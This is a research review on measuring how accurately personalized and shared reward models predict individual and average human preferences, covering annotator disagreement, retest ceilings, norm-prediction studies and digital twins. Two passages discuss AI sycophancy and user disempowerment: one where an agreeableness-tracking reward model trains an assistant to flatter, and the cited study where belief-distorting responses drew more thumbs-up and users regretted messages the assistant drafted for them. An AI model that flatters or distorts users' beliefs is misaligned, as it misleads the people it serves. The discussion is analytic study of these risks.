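This kind of filtering is normal practice. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, by having three to five people rate each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three ratings closest to each other and discarded the pair if even these differed by more than 2 points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. They then averaged the remaining ratings,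 rounded the result, and excluded pairs that rounded to zero from reward model training.

Suppose five people give ratings of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3. The procedure keeps the first three ratings, drops the two from people who preferred the first response, and records that the second response is better. Three ratings on opposite sides of zero can meet the 2-point limit only if they are all 1 or −1, and their average then always rounds to zero. So for every pair used in training, the three remaining annotators preferred the same response.

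This is reasonable if the aim is a clean shared reward model, and some of the discarded ratings were surely mistakes. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair, even after excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. A panel can also be unanimous when the population is not. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, three people drawn at random will all agree 37% of the time, and the pair will enter the benchmark with no record of the disagreement.

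### Four tests of the personal part

When a personal reward model does well on a test that includes disagreement, researchers can check in four ways whether its information about users contributed to that result.

One way to test what the personal terms contribute is to set them to zero and measure accuracy again. This is easy in Eldagla and colleagues' model, where each user's weights are a shared set plus a personal set. For a model that reads a description of the user, the equivalent is to omit the description, as *PersonaFeedback* (2025) does in its "No Persona" baseline. If accuracy falls, the personal terms were contributing to it, but they may have held information that applies to most users. Suppose nearly all users like concise replies and training stored this preference in each user's personal terms. Setting them to zero would then remove knowledge of the average user. Comparing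 the personal model with a shared model trained separately on the same data avoids this problem.

Leaving out a description can also lower accuracy merely because the model has never seen an input without one. Conversely, Ma and colleagues found that adding users' raw histories made reward models less accurate because the models had not been trained to use them. If accuracy doesn't change, the training procedure may be responsible. It usually penalizes large personal terms, and a strong penalty can shrink them until they have no effect. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated their test with a range of penalties, including none.

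Researchers can also score a user's choices with a model fitted to somebody else. If the personal terms capture only preferences that everyone shares, such as a liking for concise replies, the swap doesn't lower accuracy, so those preferences aren't mistaken for knowledge of the individual. The test works on PRISM because it doesn't need several people to have judged the same pair. But a user's own model can beat a stranger's and still be less accurate than the shared model. If the user's own model scores 66%, a stranger's 60% and the shared model 70%, the 6-point gap is evidence of distinctive accuracy, but the user would still be better off with the shared model. A stranger drawn at random will often come from another country or generation, in which case the gap may reflect only group-based accuracy. Drawing the stranger from the user's own group removes much of that effect.

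A third check is to shuffle the predictions among people who judged the same item. Each item keeps the same set of predictions, with the same average and spread, but they now belong to the wrong people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) applies this check to survey answers. Reassigning one language model's predictions among participants in the same study reduced the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, so the small association depended on matching predictions to the right people.

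When people choose between two responses, the fall in accuracy after shuffling a model's predictions among them can overstate how much personal information improves accuracy. Take the earlier group of ten people, eight of whom prefer A, and the personal model that is 80% accurate although it predicts B for four of them. If we deal its six A's and four B's out at random, accuracy falls by 24 points, to 56% on average (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). But a shared model that predicts A for everyone also scores 80%, so the personal model gains nothing over the best shared model. The fall shows that the personal model can tell these people apart to some extent, although this hasn't yet made its predictions more accurate than the shared model's. Shuffling predictions between people who judged different pairs would be misleading, because it would also destroy the model's information about the responses.

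The remaining option is to report accuracy only on contested pairs, where users disagree. In Poddar and colleagues' simulated data, two users ranked four kinds of pet, agreeing on the best and the worst but disagreeing about the order of the middle two. A shared reward model scored 94.9% on all the comparisons but 63.3% on the contested ones. Another dataset kept only pairs where one simulated user preferred the more helpful response and another preferred the more honest one. A shared model scored 49.8% on those pairs.

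The 63.3% is above chance because one simulated user was more common than the other, and a shared model can predict the majority's choice. The right baseline for contested pairs is therefore their shared ceiling, which is seldom 50%. That ceiling depends on how researchers define "contested". *CoPL* (2025) uses a version of the same data with four simulated users, which drops a pair only if all four agree. Where three users oppose one, a shared model can score 75%. Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as users in one experiment and applied a stricter rule, dropping every pair on which two or fewer disagreed with the majority.

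With real people, the contested pairs also include many on which a large majority agrees. If 90% of people prefer A, four randomly chosen annotators will still disagree 34% of the time. Other pairs are contested because the responses are nearly equal and people choose almost arbitrarily, so no model could predict their choices well. A gain on contested pairs also overstates the benefit to users. If a fifth of all pairs are contested and personal information raises accuracy on those pairs by 10 points, overall accuracy rises by 2 points.

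All four tests can miss a personal signal if the data contain an artefact. Eldagla and colleagues found one in published code for an earlier personal reward model. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could get almost every pair right from the punctuation alone, which left almost nothing for a user's preferences to explain. Held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59% when Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting.

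When the tests find no personal preferences, researchers also need to check whether their method could have detected them. Eldagla and colleagues built artificial users who disagreed on 37% of response pairs. On one split of these data, a single shared direction predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. They also planted an artificial preference in PRISM's real response pairs, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Their method can therefore detect personal preferences of roughly that strength and form, but they acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker or take a form their model can't represent.

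## Getting the average right

We measure average accuracy by comparing one prediction per item with the item mean. A shared reward model gives that prediction directly. For a personal reward model, we average its predictions for the item over all the people it predicts for. We can then calculate either the error, which is the distance between the prediction and the item mean, or the correlation across items, which doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too spread out. When people choose between two responses, we use the share who prefer each one instead of the item mean.

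Training on pooled preferences treats many people's choices as if one person had made them. This directly rewards average accuracy, because the loss on a pair is lowest when the model's probability for each response matches the share of people who prefer it. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the average loss falls from 0.69 when the model gives A a probability of 50% to 0.50 when it gives A 80%. A shared reward model can't get below 0.50 on this pair, because it would have to give different users different probabilities.

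A personal reward model can learn one annotator's own tastes, but it has far less data to learn from. Only that annotator's choices show those tastes directly, while every annotator's choices contain information about what people in general like.

### Everyday norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately AI predicts average judgments alone. The researchers combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. A sample of 555 Americans had rated how appropriate these were from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI language model, to estimate each scenario's average rating. Its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings and were off by 0.68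 points on average.

The researchers scored each participant the same way, by the average distance between that person's ratings and the item means. GPT-4.5 was closer to the means than all 555 participants. With its estimates rounded to whole numbers, the only answers participants could give, it was still closer than 553 of them. Three later models were each closer than at least 96% of participants, even with rounding. One of them, GPT-5, had a higher R² (0.91) than GPT-4.5 but a larger error (0.81 points), so its estimates matched the pattern of the averages slightly better but were further off in level or spread.

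But GPT-4.5 had an easier task, because the researchers asked it for the average and asked participants for their own opinions. Model A from the three-user example would also outperform all three users on this test, because it predicts the item means exactly, while their own ratings are between 0.67 and 1 point away on average. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference in tasks but argue that the comparison is still fair, because someone who rates appropriateness is estimating a shared norm. That is plausible when people rate crying on a bus, but much less so when they rate whether they like a chatty reply.

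A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, gave 320 people the same task as the models, which was to estimate the averages. Six language models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each behavior were simply right or wrong. But different people made different errors, so averaging their estimates greatly improved accuracy. Averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models tended to make the same errors.

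Strimling and colleagues also found such shared errors. GPT-4.5 put the appropriateness of reading in church at 2.7. The human average was 6.4, perhaps because participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. Two of the three later models also rated it too low. If reward models share errors like this, agreement among several of them is weak evidence that they have the average right.

In other tasks, too, outperforming one person is easier than matching a group's combined judgment. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* found that language models were better than most individual experts at predicting which questionnaire answers go together, but worse than the median of the experts' predictions.

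### Choosing between lives

People try to agree on norms, so norms may be unusually easy to predict. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences instead. The researchers showed Americans pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long and covering a fictional person's work, family, hobbies and death, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories came from 28 templates, in which the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. About 3,000 people made six choices each, and most made six more in a second survey. GPT-5.4, instructed to answer as an adult American, chose between the same stories.

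Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time without reasoning and 68% with it. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that, setting aside random answers, an average of 80% of people prefer the same story in a pair. They also estimated that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it, and guessed in the rest. Both of these estimates have standard errors of about 12 points, and neither is statistically distinguishable from 100%.

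A model can predict the majority's choices without making the same trade-offs as people. Because income and age at death varied at random, the researchers could calculate how much income people would give up for a longer life. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's answers implied a value for longevity 44% higher than people's did, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning, the implied value was 126% higher, a difference too large to be easily explained by chance. Reasoning therefore improved the model's predictions of people's choices, but apparently made its trade-off between income and longevity less like theirs.

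### Moral norms in reward models

These studies tested language models that answered questions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on a dataset called Moral Stories. Each story describes a situation, a person's intention and two possible actions with their consequences. One action follows a social norm and the other violates it. The researchers left out the sentence stating the norm, so a reward model could do well only if it had already learned what people generally approve of. Five leading reward models scored the norm-following action higher in 88% to 95% of stories.

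This is indirect evidence of average accuracy, because the right answers come from the dataset's labels and nobody measured how many people agreed with each label. The pairs are also easy in that their writers set out to make one action break a norm, so people probably disagree little about most of them.

High accuracy on moral norms did not carry over to other subjects either. Eurus-RM-7B scored highest of the five models on Moral Stories and lowest on a test of safe and unsafe responses. All five models also preferred sentences that fitted gender stereotypes to ones that contradicted them, although for religion they tended to prefer sentences that contradicted the stereotypes.

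The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. In another test, the models had to give the more pleasant of two situations the higher score. One model was right 42% of the time when the prompt was a fixed general question, and 69% of the time when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the model was scoring the responses as answers to a different question.

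### The average is also flattering

In research on first impressions, a perceiver could match the average profile just by thinking well of everybody, because most people describe themselves and their acquaintances favorably. Wood and Furr (2015) call this the normative-desirability confound in *The Correlates of Similarity Estimates Are Often Misleadingly Positive*.

In *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, Borkenau and Leising (2016) illustrate the parts of a profile with an imaginary man called Tim, whose traits they score from 0 to 9. We can add a judge who has a high opinion of Tim but knows nothing about him or the average person.

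| | Lazy | Self-assured | Friendly | Correlation with Tim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim | 5 | 7 | 7 | |
| Average person | 3 | 6 | 8 | .92 |
| Admiring judge | 1 | 8 | 9 | .99 |

The admiring judge's description correlates almost perfectly with Tim's profile, more closely than the average profile does. Yet the judge thinks Tim is friendlier and less lazy than average, when he is actually less friendly and lazier. A real study would need more than three traits, but this example shows how a favorable view of a person can look like knowledge of them.

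Real judges behave somewhat like this one. Borkenau and Leising report that the more people like someone, the closer their description of that person is to the average. In *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, Biesanz and Human asked some people to form the most accurate impressions they could of strangers in videos. Their descriptions matched the strangers' distinctive traits better, and the average profile less well, than descriptions by people who weren't given this instruction.

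Average accuracy is still informative despite the confound. Borkenau and Leising describe a 2015 study by Rogers and Biesanz that measured desirability separately. Some of the match with the average profile remained, which suggests that people do differ in how much they know about what others are typically like. Instead of subtracting the average profile, researchers can add a description's positivity to their model as a separate predictor, as *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* does.

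Reward models may have a similar problem, although this is an inference from personality research and none of the studies above tested it. Suppose the more agreeable response is also the more popular one in 70% of test pairs. A reward model that detected only agreeableness would then rank the more popular response higher in 70% of pairs, without assessing whether either response was correct or useful.

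The analogy is limited because a favorable view of Tim would bias a description of him, whereas a reward model is supposed to predict what people like, and they may like agreeable responses. But this model would still be wrong about the other 30% of pairs, and an assistant trained on its scores would learn to be agreeable even when people wanted a correction. Developers could check for this by testing a reward model on pairs where most people prefer the less agreeable response.

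### Whose average

An item's average judgment depends on who judged it. Suppose 70% of the choices in a dataset come from a country where 80% of people prefer A to B, and the rest come from a country where 80% prefer B. Overall, 62% of the choices favor A. A shared reward model that predicts this average perfectly will rank A higher, and it will be wrong about 80% of people in the second country.

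Developers build reward models from language models, and it is harder to tell whose average a language model has learned. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that a model represents the average person who contributed to its training data. The average contributor may differ from the average user.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four language models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants had rated 150 behaviors in particular situations, and the researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating in each society. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey averages did.

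The models also had trouble identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behavior. For the average scenario, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies was only .23 to .33, depending on the model. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Asking in the local language helped only modestly.

When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States came second. But these answers were not especially close to what Americans had said. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their actual ratings were to each model's answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

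The survey used convenience samples, and about 70% of participants were students. This probably doesn't explain the weak correlations, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation with the students' ratings only from .28 to .30. The study didn't address whether reward models keep the same default after training on human choices.

### Better than another person

Results like those from the life stories make the following argument tempting:

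1. The model predicts a user's judgments better than another person's judgments do.
2. Anything that predicts a user's judgments better than another person's judgments do must model that user well.
3. Therefore, the model models its users well.

The life-stories study supports the first premise, but the second is false. The other people in that study were choosing lives for themselves, not trying to predict anyone else's choice, so their choices are a poor standard for understanding somebody else.

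When 80% of people prefer story A, as in the ten-person example, predicting A for everybody is right 80% of the time. Predicting each person's preference from that of another person chosen at random is right only about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because the other person is sometimes in the minority. Predicting the majority preference has this advantage whenever opinion is unevenly divided, and randomness in people's answers increases it. A reward model that predicts the majority preference can therefore predict a person's judgments more accurately than another person's preferences would.

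The argument still fails if the people used for comparison are trying to predict the average, as in the follow-up study of norms. A better standard is someone who knows the user, or the user's own earlier answers. When participants in the life-stories study saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched people's choices at most 68% of the time, so there was still room to predict individuals better.

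Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 information about each participant. They first added age, gender, marital status and number of children, then answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as risk, money and long life. With all of this information, the correlation between the model's choices and people's choices rose from .33 to .36 without reasoning, and fell from .36 to .33 with reasoning. The information changed the model's choices more than asking again did, but brought them little closer to those of the people described.

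The conclusion is true if it means only that the model predicts what its users prefer as a group. Abdel Haq and colleagues claim only this, and they say they cannot establish what specific individuals prefer. The same caution applies to shared reward models' high scores on Personalized RewardBench.

### Choosing one default for everyone

For some decisions, a developer only needs accurate item means. Suppose an assistant must have one default style for all users, and the developer wants the highest total satisfaction. Each style's total is its item mean multiplied by the number of users, because people's deviations from an item mean add up to zero. If the three responses in the three-user example were the possible defaults, their totals would be 21, 15 and 9. The developer would choose Response 1, and learning that User 1 especially likes it wouldn't change that choice.

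The same is true when a developer wants to filter out responses that almost everybody dislikes, or when researchers use a language model to try out survey questions before paying participants, as Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest. If enough people have already judged the items, the developer can use the item means, which predict individuals' survey answers better than language models do.

Other aims require knowing more than the average rating. Suppose half of users rate one default at 9 and half rate it at 1, while everyone rates an alternative at 4.8. The first default has the higher mean, 5, but a developer who wants to leave few people dissatisfied would choose the alternative. To make that choice, the developer needs to know how much users disagree, but not which users hold which view.

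## Stable preference, noise and the choice of a standard

Some of the disagreement in preference data comes from people who would have answered differently on another day. Suppose all 100 users of an assistant favor reply A over reply B, but each picks A only 85% of the time because they sometimes skim or misread a reply. We would expect about 85 choices of A and 15 of B. Knowing more about the users' tastes wouldn't help a model predict who picked B, because they all favor A. Yet the result looks like a split in taste, with 15 points of accuracy to gain from personal information.

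Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, also raise the possibility that some or all of what researchers call individual differences in choices between gambles is instability within each person. To find out, researchers have to ask the same person the same question more than once.

### What repeated judgments reveal

Suppose users rate the same replies twice. If the noise on the two occasions is independent, the difference between a user's two ratings of a reply contains only noise, and half the average squared difference is the noise variance. For example, if the average squared difference is 4, the noise variance is 2. If users' deviations from the item means have a variance of 5 on a single occasion, the remaining 3 is stable and consists of the person signal and the person-by-item signal.

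When people make the same choices repeatedly, the pattern of their answers matters more than the totals. Birnbaum and Bahra imagine two people who each answer 20 blocks of questions. Each block includes two choices between a pair of gambles, one of which is better by any reasonable standard.

| | Better gamble both times | One of each | Worse gamble both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 9 blocks | 9 blocks | 2 blocks |
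| Joe | 12 blocks | 4 blocks | 4 blocks |

Jane picks the worse gamble 13 times out of 40 and Joe 12 times, but apparently for different reasons. Jane's two answers differ in 9 of the 20 blocks, which implies that she makes an error on about 34% of choices. Someone who always preferred the better gamble and made errors that often would pick the worse one twice in about 2 blocks out of 20, as Jane did. Joe's answers differ in only 4 blocks, which implies an error rate of about 11%. Errors at that rate would produce two worse choices in fewer than one block out of 20, but Joe has four such blocks. He seems to have preferred the worse gamble for part of the experiment, perhaps until he learned better. A model could in principle predict Joe's unusual choices, but not Jane's.

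Noise matters much less for item means, because it averages out over many people. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing advertisements in AI responses, then repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The reliability was .975 when the advertisements were labeled and .966 when they weren't. *LLMAdBench* cautions that these figures are not a ceiling on human performance. An average can also be stable even when individuals are very inconsistent.

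### The retest ceiling for choices

Suppose a person favors one of two responses and picks it with probability p each time, where p is at least one half. Two sessions agree if the person picks the favored response twice, which has probability p², or the other response twice, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A predictor that always names the favored response is right with probability p, and no predictor can do better on average. This is the retest ceiling. To calculate it from the agreement, we solve the equation for p:

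p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The ceiling on a predictor's accuracy is higher than the rate of agreement between repeated choices, because agreement compares two noisy choices and a predictor has to match only one. Birnbaum and Bahra's version of the formula uses the rate of reversals instead of the rate of agreement, and a 32% reversal rate implies a 20% error rate.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study from October, provides retest data on people's judgments of AI responses. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. In each pair, a language model had written one answer with access to personal information about the participant and the other without it. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

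| First preference | Same response preferred again | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | .85 |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | .71 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | .80 |

Because the slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers tested their reward model only on the strong ones. It predicted 72.8% of these correctly, which they describe as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%. But retest consistency is how often a person's two judgments agree, and a model that always predicted the person's stable preference would score higher. If a single judgment matches the stable preference 85% of the time, the reward model is about 12 points short of the best possible score.

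That calculation assumes p is the same for every pair. As with the experts who compared research reports, the same agreement could come from a mix of completely consistent and completely random choices, in which case the ceiling would be only 73.9%. The true ceiling is between 73.9% and 85%. The range is almost the same for the life-stories study, where people repeated 74% of their choices.

The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent. People who remember their first choice may repeat it to be consistent, which would make the estimated ceiling too high. People may also change their minds between sessions. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) models true preferences that drift over time, with random error added. A reward model that tracked this drift could exceed a ceiling estimated from sessions far apart. A participant who returned and answered "about the same" would not have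 counted as agreeing, even though that answer doesn't reverse the first choice.

The sample is also small. Even if we treat the 46 strong preferences as independent, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 60% to 84%, which corresponds to a p between .72 and .91. For the slight preferences, coin tosses would produce at least 17 matches out of 29 about 23% of the time, so these data can't rule out that people had no stable preference.

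### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few preference datasets include planned repeats, so *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for near-repeats in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. It used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared prompts by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 for identical prompts. Two prompts rated by the same annotator counted as similar if their cosine similarity was at least .90 in PRISM, or at least .70 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. A similar pair counted as inconsistent if the annotator's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

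By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Neither figure measures only noise. In PRISM, the prompts in each pair matched, but only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had identical replies, and the same model wrote both replies in only 44 of those. In the 71 pairs with different replies, the annotator may have liked one reply more.

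The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in each of the other four, one prompt was more harmful. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, the 240 include 106 cases in which annotators sensibly rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher. The three equivalent pairs are more informative. On these, 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

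In one of the 44 exact repeats in PRISM, an annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one, and another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, an annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. They acknowledge that these classifications are their own interpretations.

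Some of these cases may have another explanation. PRISM participants rated up to four replies side by side, so the same greeting could have been the best of one set and the worst of another. And if somebody rates every reply higher on one day than on the next, their ratings change without changing their choices between replies. The inconsistency in PRISM's ratings therefore can't be converted into a retest ceiling for choices.

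Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should find out whether annotators have stable preferences before building personal reward models for them. They accept that many judgments probably reflect stable preferences, especially judgments between clearly better and clearly worse replies. They also accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning. But they reject the assumption that inconsistency is random and averages out. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. When the researchers simulated panels of five drawn only from the more consistent half, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts.

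However, that analysis measured inconsistency by how much an annotator's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, compared with how much they varied among randomly chosen prompts. An annotator who carefully distinguished mild requests from serious ones within a theme would therefore score as inconsistent. Planned repeats would avoid this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add only $250 to a cost of $5,000.

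Repeated judgments don't reveal every problem with the data. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Both can be consistent, and a personal reward model could predict both accurately, but it would have learned a difference in how they read the question, and they may want the same thing from an assistant.

### Right by one standard, wrong by another

Even when a person's choices are consistent, developers have to decide which of their judgments a model should predict. Suppose a woman asks an assistant what to write to her partner after an argument. One reply is a complete message, and the other asks what she wants him to understand. She prefers the complete message, and chooses it again three days later. When asked to think it over and explain her choice, she decides that the other reply would have been more useful. A month after sending the message,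 she regrets it because it didn't sound like her. A reward model that scores the complete message higher correctly predicts her first and repeated choices, but not her considered judgment or what she later endorses.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found real cases of such regret. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

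This doesn't establish that the people who gave a thumbs-up were the ones who had regrets, and severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But a reward model trained on the thumbs-up would learn to give such responses higher scores. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless responses, and it sometimes scored the response with more potential for distortion higher. They suggest that users' short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but they note that some people may just want to defer to an AI.

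People can correct careless first answers when they reconsider them. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. When they later reviewed their own work, they identified errors on 188 of 500 items. That rate is probably higher than usual, because the study used items that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

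But thinking about a preference doesn't always make people's accounts of it more accurate. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email, yet urgency didn't predict which emails they wanted help with. They also underestimated how much the effort an email required influenced them. The researchers suggest that people gave reasons that sounded professionally acceptable. The woman's explanation of her choice could be inaccurate in the same way.

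*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an outcome by whether the person still supports it at a chosen later time, and acknowledges that the verdict depends on the time chosen. The woman might regret her message after a month and be glad of it after a year. The assistant's advice in the meantime could also influence what she comes to value.

The highest accuracy a reward model can reach also depends on the standard it is scored against. In *TASTE* (2026), panels of five designers compared AI-generated designs, and on average a designer's vote matched the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. This is the most that a reward model could score on the individual designers' votes if it made the same prediction for every designer. *TASTE* treats it as a natural upper limit for predicting the majority vote, but a model that always identified the majority would score 100% on that task.

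### Self-reports and other criteria

Psychologists who study judgments of personality face the same problem. The dating-profile study compared strangers' impressions with daters' descriptions of themselves, but people can be mistaken about themselves. Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, argued that we can't say how accurate people's judgments are without first asking "Compared to what?" The practical criteria he recommended were whether different judges agree about a person and whether their judgments predict what the person does.

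Funder reports that people's descriptions of themselves usually correlate .30 to .60 with descriptions by others who know them well. He considers agreement necessary for accuracy but not sufficient, because a friend may have accepted the person's own account. If two judges disagree about a trait, at least one is wrong, and it may be the person being described. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* cites research suggesting that other people's ratings are sometimes more valid than self-ratings when researchers check both against outside criteria.

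Behavior is also a difficult standard, because a single action depends heavily on the situation. Funder cites a study in which researchers needed 1,440 direct measurements of behavior over eight weeks to approach the reliability and validity of the average rating from three people who knew the person.

One reply to this dispute is that researchers don't have to choose a single criterion. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* assumes that there is a truth about a person's traits and that several imperfect criteria can approximate it. It quotes Funder's later advice to gather as many criteria as possible. According to research that Tissera and colleagues cite, self-ratings combined with ratings from friends and relatives predict behavior at a first meeting better than either alone. This makes sense if the two sources make different mistakes. For example, people may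 flatter themselves, and a friend may see them only in certain situations.

Developers could combine criteria for reward models in the same way, but only if the criteria are imperfect measures of the same thing. A user's choices on two nearby days usually measure the same preference, so averaging them reduces noise. The woman, however, may have wanted the complete message at the time and later wished she had not sent it. An average of her first choice and her later regret would then describe neither. In such cases, developers would learn more by measuring a model's accuracy against each criterion separately.

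## Getting individual differences right in survey answers

Distinctive accuracy is easier to measure in surveys than in most preference datasets, because many people answer the same questions, so each question has an item mean to subtract. Most research on predicting individuals' survey answers tests digital twins, and the published results range from impressive to poor. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers score the twins.

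### Two correlations that are easy to confuse

Suppose a survey asks people to rate how much they enjoy weekends, paying taxes and twenty other things. A researcher can compare a twin's predictions with the real ratings in two ways. The within-person correlation is calculated across all the questions for one person, and is high if the predicted ratings are higher for the things that person rated higher. The within-item correlation is calculated across all the people for one question, and is high if the predicted ratings are higher for the people who gave higher ratings.

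Item means inflate the within-person correlation. Nearly everyone prefers weekends to taxes, so a twin that predicts this preference for everyone will correlate with nearly everyone's answers. In the three-user example, Model A has no information about individuals, yet its within-person correlations are .94, .87 and 1.00. Model B has every user's exact deviations but reaches only .76 for User 1 and zero for User 2. Item means do not inflate Model A's within-item correlation in this way.

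Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated within-person and within-item correlations for twins of the people in Twin-2K-500, using several language models and 17 tasks. The within-person correlations, which they call profile correlations, were medium to large. For the same predictions, most of the within-item correlations were below .30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

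A good within-person correlation may be no higher than the one you would get by using other people's average answers as the predictions. Ahn and colleagues calculated the correlation for 1,567 people and their twins, and the mean was .350. When they replaced each twin's predictions with the average answers of all the other participants, the mean rose to .415.

### What 85% accuracy means

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known digital twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer asked participants about their lives and their views on social and political topics. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers created each twin by putting the participant's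 interview transcript in a language model's prompt, then asked the model the same survey questions.

The first version of the paper, as Ahn and colleagues summarize it, reported that the twins reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own. This is normalized accuracy, the twin's accuracy divided by the person's consistency on retest. Even a predictor with no information about the person scores above zero on this scale, so the 85% doesn't mean that the twins captured 85% of what makes people's answers their own. The November 2026 revision, which uses a newer language model, lets us calculate that predictor's score. The last column below divides each accuracy by the participants' retest consistency of 79.5%.

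| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer, without using the interviews, would give a normalized accuracy of about 75%. This suggests that only about 10 of the 85 percentage points depended on information about the individual, though the comparison is rough because the 85% came from an older model.

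Those points still matter because the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the participants' own consistency is only 20.2 points. Demographics closed about 5% of that gap, the interview closed half, and the interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds. In a further test with 200 participants, Park and colleagues compared each twin with a generic twin given no information about anyone. Twins with only demographics matched the generic twin's answers 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time. Twins with interviews and survey answers matched the generic twin 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. These twins do have distinctive accuracy, and the result doesn't depend on repeating the person's interview answers to the same questions, because the researchers had removed 27 survey questions that closely matched interview questions. Including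 them would have raised the interview twins' accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

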